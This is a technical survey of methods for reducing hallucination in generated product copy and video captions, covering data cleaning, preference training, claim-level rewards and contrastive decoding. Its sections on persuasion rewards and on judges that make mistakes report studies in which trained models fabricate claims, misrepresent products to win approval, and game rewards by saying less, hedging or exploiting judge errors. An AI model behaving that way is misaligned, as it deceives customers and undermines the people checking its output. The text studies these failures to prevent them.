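| Study | Method | Faithful | Fluent | Table entries mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filippova | No tags | 51% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Filippova | Tags from shared words | 76% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Filippova | Tags from two models | 66% | 96% | 4.5 |
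| Rebuffel and colleagues | Unsupported words deleted before training | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 |
| Rebuffel and colleagues | Three branches | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 |

Deleting the marked words from the training examples produced the most faithful texts, but also the shortest. For a table describing Wayne R. Dynes as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, the model trained on the shortened examples wrote only that he is a professor.

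Training with deletions did much more harm on ToTTo's original, uncleaned references. Only 9% of the resulting model's texts were fully fluent, compared with 50% for the three-branch model. The three-branch model also had more fully factual texts, 56% against 50%, while the model with Filippova's shared-word tags had 32%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 texts, so the difference between 56% and 50% is too small to be meaningful. The loss of fluency is more convincing, and the obvious cause is that the deletions had turned many of the training texts into fragments.

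A team that uses a hosted model can't add branches to the model's decoder, but it can still use word labels to decide which phrases an editor or another model should rewrite.

### Captions written by other models

Cleaning video captions is harder because no record lists what the video contains. Some cleaning steps don't check whether captions are true. For a set of about 28 million captions, *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) lists rules that enforce a fixed format, correct impossible timings and drop empty entries. A well-formatted caption that mentions a toaster would pass even if the video didn't show one. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a small language model rewrote captions to remove repetition and was instructed to do so "vividly". A text-only model can't check a caption against the video, and asking for vivid language may lead it to add details.

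A better filter compares the caption with the video. *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote detailed captions and GPT-5 removed whatever the videos didn't support. People reviewed some of the failures and improved the instructions. The final set had about 4,000 pairs. Yet a model fine-tuned on it still hallucinated significantly, especially about the order and timing of events. The researchers think it imitated the detailed style without learning to see the details. They give no error rate for this, but their account suggests that clean captions may not be enough.

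*Reviso* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter process to train a captioning system. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted captions, which people selected, merged and corrected. A smaller model then produced its own caption and a record of the parts of the video it had inspected. Gemini compared the facts in this caption with the corrected version and checked whether the inspected frames supported the important facts.

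If a caption failed, the smaller model generated another. After a set number of failures, Gemini took over, and could process the video again with feedback on which facts were missing or unsupported. This is a sensible way to keep rare examples, because deleting every failed caption would remove many of the hardest videos. However, Gemini sometimes checked its own captions, and may have passed some that it should have rejected.

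On DREAM-1K, Reviso reached 42.3% precision and 37.0% recall, compared with 36.3% and 34.0% for the original Qwen3.5-9B. But Reviso also inspects selected parts of the video more closely and was trained with reinforcement learning, so these gains don't measure the effect of the filtering alone.

Giving the rewriting model better evidence may help too. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet expanded short captions using the video and the human-written captions. The researchers looked through the results and concluded that the human captions reduced hallucination, but gave no figure for the reduction.

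The clearest measured improvement is in captions for still images. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the share of captions without hallucinations rose from 48.3% to 77.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. More than a fifth of the captions still contained hallucinations, and some of those captions would end up in the next model's training data.

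Labels for hallucinated captions can be unreliable. In *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025), people checked 400 labelled captions and agreed with 97.5% of the labels for correct captions but only 78% of those for hallucinated ones. If a filter deleted every caption labelled as hallucinated, about 22% of its deletions could be mistakes. Labelling individual phrases would waste less data. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) provides 1,167 captions with the unsupported parts marked, and training on such examples made video-language models better at finding unsupported parts. The experiments did not test whether a captioning model trained with these labels makes fewer errors.

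Leaving out a doubtful detail is probably safer than keeping it. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) tested this for the reverse task, generating video from text, and found that incomplete captions did less harm in training than false ones. Later fine-tuning partly repaired models trained on captions that were at least 70% accurate, but didn't help those trained on captions that were at most 50% accurate. The result may not carry over to caption writing, where a model trained on incomplete texts could learn to omit details.

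### Generated product texts with wrong attributes

A shop with too few clean examples might use a language model to create more. Negri, Martínez Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon with Claude Haiku in *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce*. Their system takes a real product, chooses one attribute and has the model rewrite the text around it. In half the cases, the model changes the attribute's value consistently throughout the text. In a quarter, it deliberately inserts a wrong value, and in the remaining quarter it removes all mention of the attribute.

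The wrong and incomplete examples are meant to train models that extract attributes from product texts, since those models must cope with contradictions and missing facts. If a writing model were trained on the same examples without their labels, about a quarter of them would teach it to contradict the record. With labels, they could serve as the bad answers in training that compares good and bad answers.

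Even the examples meant to be correct need checking. Human evaluators looked at 2,000 generated products and found natural language in 99.6% and a valid value for the chosen attribute in 96.5%. But when the model had to remove an attribute, only 88.3% of the products were consistent. Across all three types, 7.0% had acceptable unrequested changes and 4.2% had major ones.

Some of these changes are easy to miss because they look sensible. When the system raised an antenna's rating from 18 to 24 dBi, it also changed the cable length from 15 to 20 feet and the adapter's power from 2,000 to 2,500 milliwatts. When it changed a drink's flavour from Madagascan vanilla to chocolate, it also changed the origin to Switzerland. Negri and colleagues treat the new origin as evidence that the model has learned how attributes relate to each other. In training data for a model that writes text from records,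 however, the new origin adds a divergence between the text and the record unless somebody also changes the record.

The generated data worked well for its intended purpose. An extraction model reached 60.5% accuracy when trained on it, 60.8% when trained on real data, and 68.8% when trained on a mixture of the two. But this test used only the examples meant to be correct, and it measured whether a model can find a value in a text. It did not measure whether a model can write text without inventing values.

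Suppose the shop asks a model to rewrite its kettle text for a capacity of 2.2 litres, and the model also raises the power from 2,200 to 3,000 watts because larger kettles are often more powerful. If the program updates only the capacity field in the record, the new pair trains the writing model to ignore the power field. The shop should extract all the values from the generated text, including those nobody asked to change, and compare them with the updated record.

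## Training with preferences and rewards for faithfulness

Preference training teaches a model by comparing faithful texts with unfaithful ones, whereas next-word training, even on clean texts, only gives it examples to imitate. Each example in preference training contains a source and two texts, and a person or program marks the more faithful one. The model then learns to write that text more often and the other less often.

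For the steel-coloured kettle, whose record gives no boiling time, the shop could use this pair:

- Preferred: "This kettle holds 1.7 litres and runs at 2,200 watts."
- Rejected: "This kettle holds 1.7 litres and boils in three minutes."

A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

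Here $x$ is the source with the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred text (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a text under the model being trained, which has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy made before this training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a higher value generally keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

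The two kettle texts share their first six words, so the probability of those words cancels out of the bracket and only the endings affect the loss. Suppose the frozen copy gives "runs at 2,200 watts" a probability of 2% and "boils in three minutes" 6%. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training raises the first probability to 4% and lowers the second to 3%, the bracket becomes $\ln 2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.63.

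The loss would be the same if the probabilities fell to 1% and 0.75%. The model would then write the faithful ending half as often as before, and the missing probability would go to other endings, perhaps including "is dishwasher safe". After DPO, the shop therefore needs to count the errors in new drafts, not just check that the model ranks the training pairs correctly.

### Pairs that require the video

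A preference pair trains a model to use the video only if the video is needed to tell which text is better. If the preferred texts are always shorter or plainer, the model can lower the loss by writing short, plain texts.

*Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* introduced a "hallucinate-then-correct" method in November 2025 that keeps length and style nearly the same within each pair. The method starts with detailed captions of segments from ActivityNet, a collection of everyday videos. A language model adds one error to each caption, which could be a changed attribute, a changed quantity, a substituted action, conflated details or events in the wrong order. The model then corrects that error without changing the surrounding words. For the kettle clip, the false caption might end "pours hot water into two mugs" and the corrected one "pours hot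 water into one mug".

A single word could still indicate whether a caption was true or false, for instance if "two" occurred mostly in false captions. The researchers looked for words that were much more frequent in one group than the other and removed the 2% of captions that relied on them most. They repeated this 15 times, which would remove about a quarter of the captions if each round took 2% of those remaining. The final set had 117,171 examples.

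These examples train a judge instead of the writing model. The judge is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that decides whether a video segment supports a caption. Its training method, ORPO, is related to DPO but needs no frozen copy of the model. The preferred output is a correct verdict and the rejected output is a wrong one. In some examples, the judge describes the segment before giving its verdict. Training raised its accuracy on the VideoHallucer benchmark from 67.8% to 75.4%. The doubtful labels for hallucinated captions mentioned in the last section come from this training set.

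The judge then supplied part of the reward for a second model, which must list timestamped evidence before answering questions about videos. The 7-billion-parameter version's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 38.8 to 45.1. Because the benchmarks test question answering and the training also rewarded correct answers and the right format, the gain doesn't show how much the judge would reduce hallucination in captions or advertisements.

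A shop could also use such pairs to train its writing model directly with DPO. It would help to use each pair with two clips, one showing one mug and the other showing two, so that the text preferred for the first clip is the rejected text for the second. Suppose training shifts the model's preference between the texts by the same amount $h$ whichever clip it receives. The average loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\sigma(\beta h) + \ln\sigma(-\beta h)\right],$$

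which is lowest at $h = 0$, where it equals the starting value of 0.69. The model can improve only by responding to the difference between the clips. Huang and colleagues consider this general approach, called counterfactual training, a promising way to stop models from relying on what usually happens.

### Rewards for single claims

DPO typically uses pairs prepared in advance, whereas reinforcement learning scores texts that the model writes during training. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several captions for the same video and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes the captions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

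The reward has to be a single number, but a program can calculate it from verdicts on individual claims. Gao and colleagues did this with CuRe, a reward for video captioning that they published in July 2026. Their model writes eight captions per video. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, splits each caption into claims, checks them against the video and matches the supported ones with claims in a reference caption by Gemini 3.0 Pro. In its basic form, the calculation is

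$$p = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the caption}} \qquad r = \frac{\text{matched claims}}{\text{all claims in the reference}}$$

$$R = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,r,$$

with a further penalty for excessive length. Unsupported claims lower the precision $p$, and missing claims lower the recall $r$.

The full version gives only half credit for a supported claim that the reference doesn't contain. Otherwise, the model could earn rewards by listing trivial details, such as the colour of every background tile. But a caption can also lose reward for mentioning something important that Gemini overlooked.

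Gao and colleagues used the DREAM-1K benchmark to compare several rewards, starting each time from the same model, which had already learned to imitate Gemini's captions.

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.4% | 38.8% |
| + one score for the whole caption | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| + claim recall only | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| + claim precision only | 43.1% | 34.6% |
| + basic precision and recall | 42.0% | 36.0% |
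| + full CuRe reward | 48.2% | 36.3% |

The full reward raised precision by 17 points and lowered recall by less than three points. Surprisingly, it gave higher precision than the reward for precision alone. Gao and colleagues could repeat few runs because a large model has to check every caption during training, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

A cartoon clip with SpongeBob and a sack illustrates the kind of error that became rarer. Without CuRe training, Qwen3-VL-30B mistook the impact lines around the sack for spraying water and wrote that SpongeBob was getting drenched. This made a more coherent story than the trained model's caption, but the frames didn't show it. The trained model described the sack, the lines around it and a hand reaching towards it.

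### When saying less pays

The safest way to avoid false claims is to make very few claims. Suppose the kettle clip shows ten facts worth mentioning. One caption makes only two claims, that there is a kettle and that it is steel-coloured. Another makes ten claims, eight correct and two false.

| | Short caption | Full caption |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Facts covered | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
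| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Recall | 20% | 80% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The short caption scores higher when the reward is precision alone, but the full caption clearly scores higher under F1. With Gao and colleagues' weights, the full caption scores only slightly higher. A weight on precision above 0.75 would reverse this, so a small change in one setting could train the model to include very little in its captions.

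In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the precision-only reward lowered recall by about four points. The effect was stronger in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which used captions for still images. When a judge gave each caption one overall score, the captions became much shorter during training, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. The model's score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge had no reference caption. The preference-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which had a low hallucination cost but an 85% omission cost, may have changed in the same way during training.

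The alternative in *ClaimDiff-RL* is to have the judge list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then check each difference against the image. The judge can find an error in either caption, or in both. One version of the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{ref}}}{2WD},$$

where $E_{\text{model}}$ and $E_{\text{ref}}$ are the error totals for the two captions, weighted by severity, $D$ is the number of differences and $W$ is the highest severity weight. A caption with the same error total as the reference earns 0.5. This reward raised the score for numbers of objects to 49.8.

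The severity weights determine how cautious the model becomes. On 160 test images, the average caption had these errors:

| Weights, from least to most severe | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from the first setting to the last removed two hallucinations for every fact lost. That is probably a good tradeoff for an advertisement, but a worse one for a description written for blind viewers.

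The model that lists timestamped evidence found another way to say less. Its reward was at first the average of the judge's scores, so the model learned to list only the evidence most likely to pass. The researchers changed the reward to

$$R = \frac{\text{sum of the scores}}{\max(0.6 + 0.8n,\; n)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pieces of evidence. One piece with a score of 0.95 now earns 0.68, and three pieces that average 0.80 earn 0.80. Under a plain average, the single piece would have won. The correction has no effect beyond three pieces, so a long video would need a different formula or a separate test of coverage. The researchers also found that rewarding truthful evidence alone didn't improve the model's answers. They needed a second reward for answers that another model could work out from the listed evidence.

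A model can also avoid errors by hedging. "The kettle may be steel or possibly plastic" is hard to refute but useless to a customer. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one vague phrase per 90 words of caption and cuts the reward by about 10% for each further one. But the program counts phrases like "appears" and "roughly" without checking whether the caution is justified. A shop should exempt cases where the evidence is unclear, such as when the record doesn't state the material.

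### Rewards for persuasion

A shop might prefer to reward its model for advertisements that sell. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of reward using descriptions of electronic products from Amazon. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, with instructions to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose which product to buy. The researchers then trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

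Their best-known result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. One version had a 6.3% gain in sales and a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the other had a 5.9% gain and a 14.0% rise. "Sales" here means success against the untrained model, so a 6.3% gain means winning 56.3% of the comparisons instead of half.

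The 14.0% is also a relative increase. The share of pitches flagged as misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. When El and Zou repeated the check three times, the results for the untrained model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this increase could be noise.

The wider pattern is more convincing, because misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and type of simulated customer, though some increases were small. The clearest rise for Llama was from 2.44% to 3.58%, with customers described only by traits such as age and income. Qwen's misrepresentation also rose with the first type of customer, from 0.91% to 1.43% or 1.27% depending on the training method, but its sales hardly changed, so false claims can become more common without helping the seller.

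The flagged share probably misses many unsupported additions, because GPT-4o judged whether a pitch encouraged or excused unfair or deceptive business practices, not whether the product description supported every claim. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone" when the description didn't mention silicone. This is the same kind of error as "stainless steel" in the first kettle draft.

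Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. They saw only the two pitches, so they had little chance of noticing a false claim. Actual customers might return the product or leave a bad review, but too late to affect a reward based on the initial sale.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect of training for approval. It compared Llama 3 8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The model acted as a shopping assistant that received a table of product features and answered a customer who wanted a particular feature.

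| What the table showed about the feature | Assistant claimed it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row matches the shop's situation whenever the record has no boiling time. Before training, the assistant usually said it didn't know. In separate multiple-choice tests, the training appeared to damage the model's knowledge of the facts less than its tendency to report them. The model is small and old, so the rates may not apply to current systems, but the experiment isolates the problem well.

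More recent work found a similar effect when models worked from a list of evidence instead of a product record. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models as prosecutors in historical London trials. They rewarded the models according to how much they raised a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when playing a house seller, a role they had not been trained for.

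Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favour it over invented evidence. The best balance came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, penalties for misleading ones, and a few honest examples. Training the models to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

A persuasive aim doesn't always produce this much invention. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which may have been too few. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote certain books used superlatives and emotional language far more often for those books than for others, but outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common. These models were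 told to sell but weren't trained with rewards for sales, so a shop that wants livelier copy would be safer changing its prompt before trying that kind of training.

### Judges that make mistakes

A claim-level reward depends on the judge's accuracy. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini 3 Pro's judgements and found 87% correct. Gemini and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately on which captions had more hallucinations (a correlation of 0.54) and less on which had more missing facts (0.33). Without a reference caption, Gemini found fewer errors in the same captions, with the average falling from 1.52 to 0.97 for hallucinations and from 0.80 to 0.44 for missing facts.

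Training can exploit such gaps. Suppose a claim earns 1 point if the judge accepts it and costs $c$ points if the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts it with probability $a$, the expected reward is $a - c(1-a)$, so making the claim pays whenever

$$a > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Suppose the judge accepts the false claim "boils in three minutes" 70% of the time because nothing in the clip clearly rules it out. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, so including the claim raises the expected reward. Raising the penalty to 3 moves the threshold to 75%, which discourages the false claim but also any true claim that the judge accepts only 70% of the time.

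The judge's measured accuracy can also become out of date during training. Suppose the shop's drafts contain 100 errors, 80 of them invented objects and 20 invented boiling times. The judge catches 95% of the objects and 30% of the times, or 82% of all errors. Training then removes nine tenths of the invented objects but none of the boiling times. Only 28 errors remain, but the judge now catches about 14 of them, or 49%. A team should therefore have people check the judge again on drafts from the trained model.

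Using the same model for the reward and the final evaluation hides this problem. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference captions, supplied the reward and counted the errors, although other benchmarks supported some of the gains. In the courtroom experiment, one Qwen model played the juror and also identified the fabricated claims. The final evaluation should therefore be done by people or a different model.

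A shop can also check some claims with a program instead of a judge. The program can compare the stated capacity and power with the record, deduct points for numbers that don't match and reward the draft for including the facts a buyer needs. A video judge then needs to assess only what the clip shows, and claims that neither source covers, such as "dishwasher safe", can receive a fixed penalty. It is safer to leave sales figures out of the reward, but the shop can still use them to choose between drafts that people have already checked.

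## Steering word choice during generation

A team can change a model's word probabilities through training, or leave the model as it is and change the rule that picks words from those probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, while sampling picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities. If a model gives "mug" 90% and "bowl" 10%, greedy decoding always writes "mug", and sampling writes "bowl" in about one draft in ten. Greedy decoding doesn't help when the most probable word is false, which can happen when the model relies more on common word patterns than on the picture.

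### Comparing the real video with a damaged one

Contrastive decoding tries to correct such cases. At each step, the model scores every candidate word twice, once with the real video and once with a damaged version, such as one covered in visual noise. These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities. The program combines them as

$$\text{new score} = (1+\alpha) \times \text{real score} - \alpha \times \text{damaged score},$$

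where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose the draft for the steel-coloured kettle has reached "fills the mug with", and $\alpha = 1$:

| Word | Score with real video | Score with damaged video | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| water | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2 × 2.6 − 1.2 = 4.0 |

The model's choice changes from "coffee" to "water". Damaging the clip barely lowers the score for "coffee", so that score comes mostly from word patterns learned in training, whereas the score for "water" depends on what the clip shows. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "coffee" would fall from 60% to 31%.

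*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the contrast helps a true word against a false one only if the damage lowers the true word's score more. Here "water" drops by 1.4 and "coffee" by 0.2, so "water" gains 1.2 on "coffee". If the drops were reversed, the contrast would strengthen the error.

Subtraction can also raise the scores of implausible words. If "gravel" scored −1.0 with the real video and −6.5 with the damaged one, its new score would be 4.5, higher than that of "water". Most systems therefore add a plausibility filter, which keeps only words with at least a fraction $\beta$ of the top word's original probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the filter removes "gravel" because its original probability is about 2% of that of "coffee".

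The same idea works for records. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes context-aware decoding, which compares a model's word probabilities with and without the source text. For the kettle, leaving out the product record should make "1.7" much less probable.

### Removing the motion

Visual noise hides objects as well as movement, so it is an imprecise way to correct errors about actions. In *MHBench*, Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well 11 models followed movement by asking whether a video showed an action, such as opening a book, then repeating the question with the video reversed and with a still picture. No model got all three versions right for any of the 100 videos.

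Their benchmark, MHBench, has 1,200 videos of 20 kinds of action, their opposites, and scenes with the same objects but no completed action. Their remedy, MotionCD, runs the model on the video forwards and backwards and uses the average of the two scores as the damaged score. The average keeps the objects but should cancel the direction of movement. The formula then simplifies to

$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) \times \text{forward score} - \frac{\alpha}{2} \times \text{reversed score}.$$

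Kong and colleagues found that $\alpha = 20$ worked best, which gives 11 times the forward score minus 10 times the reversed score. Suppose "fills" has a forward score of 5.0 and a reversed score of 4.9, while "empties" has scores of 5.2 and 5.4. The new scores are 6.0 and 3.2, so "fills" ranks higher. But a setting this strong also turns a random error of 0.1 in a score into an error of about 1.

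The reported gain of up to 15.1% is a rise of 15.1 points in F1, from 50.1 to 65.2, for VideoChat2-Mistral on questions with three options. Kong and colleagues tuned the settings on this model, apparently with the same questions, which probably inflates the result. With the same settings, VideoChat2 rose from 34.9 to 40.9, and Video-LLaVA rose from 30.8 to 33.9, which is about the level of random guessing.

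The type of damage mattered a great deal. For VideoChat2-Mistral, the results were:

| Damaged version | Both questions in a pair correct | F1 on three-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 19.4% | 50.1 |
| No video at all | 16.7% | 48.2 |
| Visual noise | 30.0% | 51.9 |
| One frame repeated | 9.7% | 54.4 |
| Frames shuffled | 24.3% | 58.1 |
| Forward and reversed averaged | 36.3% | 65.2 |

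Removing the video made both results worse, and repeating one frame halved the share of correct pairs.

### Choosing the damage for each case

TriCD, which Xing, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced in February 2026, learns which damage to apply. A small controller reads the video and the question and selects from eight distortions. Another component produces a third set of scores by emphasising prominent objects and movement. The program combines the three sets as

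$$q = q_o + 0.8\,(q_p - q_o) + 0.4\,(q_o - q_n),$$

where $q_o$ is the original score, $q_p$ the score with emphasis and $q_n$ the score with damage. The video-language model stays frozen, and reinforcement learning trains only the small components, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

TriCD raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.60 to 0.67 for VideoLLaMA3-7B. The claimed average gain of over 10% is relative (9.6% and 12.0%), and the absolute gains are six and seven percentage points. TriCD's small components were trained on 70% of the benchmark's videos, while the rival methods had no such training. The test used another 10% of the videos, or roughly 80. When random distortions replaced TriCD's learned choice of distortions, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell to 0.63, below the unmodified model's 0.67.

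MotionCD helped much less here than on MHBench, adding about one point for each model. An appendix seems to swap the code sources of MotionCD and a related method, and if the results are swapped too, MotionCD gained about two points. Many of the questions weren't about motion, which put MotionCD at a slight disadvantage, but the results suggest that a shop shouldn't expect the original 15-point gain with a newer model.

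Both methods roughly double the computing time. On one graphics card, Qwen3-VL-8B took 3.89 seconds per question by itself, 8.05 with MotionCD and 9.12 with TriCD.

Two other methods choose which parts of the input to damage without training a controller. *MACD* (Xiao and Zhou, 2026) uses an object detector to find the objects in a video, then adjusts how heavily to mask each one until the model has the most trouble predicting the words of the user's question. It uses the question because the model's draft answer may already contain a hallucination. This could work less well for a shop that sends the same brief with every clip, because "write an advertisement for this product" gives little guidance on which details matter.

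*SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight given to two damaged versions of the video at every word. One version has visual noise, and the other blends each frame's features with the average of all frames, which blurs the order of events but keeps the objects. The method measures how much each kind of damage shifts the model's attention between frames and gives more weight to the kind that shifts it more. Using only one kind of damage can reduce one type of error and increase another. In the paper's results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a contrast with dropped frames raised the score on the order of events from 53% to 64% but lowered the score on scene changes from 64% to 59%.

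*Thinking by Subtraction (2026)* reduces computation by applying the contrast only where the model is uncertain, though for text reasoning rather than video. The method would not correct a false phrase that the model writes confidently.

### Results on free captions

Kong et al. and Xing et al. tested their methods only on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The ARGUS tests showed that such results only weakly predict how accurately a model writes open-ended text.

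*Bidirectional Likelihood Estimation with Multi-Modal Large Language Models for Text-Video Retrieval* (2025) reports that a related method, CPN decoding, improved free-form captions on three video datasets. In one example, it removed a false claim that people were trimming a dog's nails, when in fact the dog was licking its feet. *SynPO* (2025) describes using contrastive decoding to write captions for preference training, which would require the extra computation only while the training data is being prepared.

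The most careful tests of free captions use still images, and their results are much worse. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had three models caption 500 images and counted the captions that mentioned an object not in the image. They tested two kinds of contrast: VCD, which adds noise to the image, and SID, which keeps only the visual tokens that seem least useful.

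| How the program picks words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with plausibility filter | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Filter and VCD contrast | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Filter and SID contrast | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best with all three models and needs no second computation. The filter alone also beat the filter with a contrast in five of six comparisons. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the VCD contrast with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. These findings extend those in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), which attributed improvements on a yes-or-no image test largely to a general shift towards one answer and to the filter's resemblance to greedy decoding.

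The measure covers only 80 kinds of object, and the main comparison does not combine greedy decoding with a contrast, so a good contrast might still help. CONCOR gives some evidence for this. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on 2,000 images to check whether the contrast favoured the true objects. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD's contrast favoured them in only 42% of cases, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, which alters the model's internal visual features, favoured them in 98% of cases and raised accuracy to 83.1%.

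Strengthening the contrast from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 3$ improved AvisC's result to 87.2% but reduced VCD's to 63.3%. A method can also be reliable on one model and harmful on another. A contrast based on misleading instructions favoured the true object in 94% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, but in only 6% with InstructBLIP-13B.

Chen and colleagues also found that all five contrastive methods they tried on captions increased the number of descriptive words. In a separate test, a more descriptive opening raised the share of continuations with a hallucinated object from 20% to 32%. This matters for a shop that wants lively copy, because a method that corrects a noun may also add adjectives.

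The shop should therefore start with greedy decoding and use it as the baseline for any contrast. It could collect 100 points in its own drafts where an editor knows both the true word and the model's false one. It could then count how often the contrast favours the true word. If the share isn't well above half, a larger $\alpha$ will probably do more harm.

### Confident decoding for tables

The idea of separating evidence from habit is older than these video methods. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, gave each word in a text written from a table a confidence score:

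$$C = A + (1 - A) \times B$$

Here $A$ estimates, from 0 to 1, how much the word depends on the table, and $B$ is the word's probability under a separate language model that learns common sentence patterns. A word gets a high score if it depends on the table or is an ordinary connecting word.

One table about a man named Frank Lino gave his date and place of birth and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". An ordinary model called him a "criminal defense attorney", although he belonged to a crime family. With illustrative values for $A$ and $B$, the scores might be:

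| Word | $A$ | $B$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Brooklyn | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| attorney | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The program multiplies each word's probability by a power of its confidence, so "attorney" becomes less likely. After giving Lino's birth details, the confident model wrote only that he was "an American".

On 500 WikiBio examples, the share of faithful sentences rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Coverage of the table fell slightly, from 39.4% to 37.8%, and the average text shrank from 19.1 to 17.0 words. Raters also accepted facts found only in the reference text, so the faithfulness rates would be lower under the shop's rules.

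Confident decoding needs retraining, because the model has to learn the scores and train on the parts of each reference that score highly. Most of the improvement seems to have come from this training rather than from the word-choice rule, though the networks tested are old. Removing the rule lowered PARENT precision only from 79.52 to 79.47, while removing the special training lowered it to 78.25.

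### Forcing and forbidding values

For exact facts, a program can simply restrict the choice. In constrained decoding, it sets the probability of every forbidden word to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{w \in \mathcal{A}} p(w)} \quad \text{for } y \in \mathcal{A},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed words. After "holds", the program could allow only the value in the capacity field, so the model would have to write "1.7 litres".

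The allowed set has to depend on the field; otherwise "holds 2,200 litres" will pass, as it does with PARENT. The program also has to track values across tokens, since a model may write "1.7" as "1", "." and "7".

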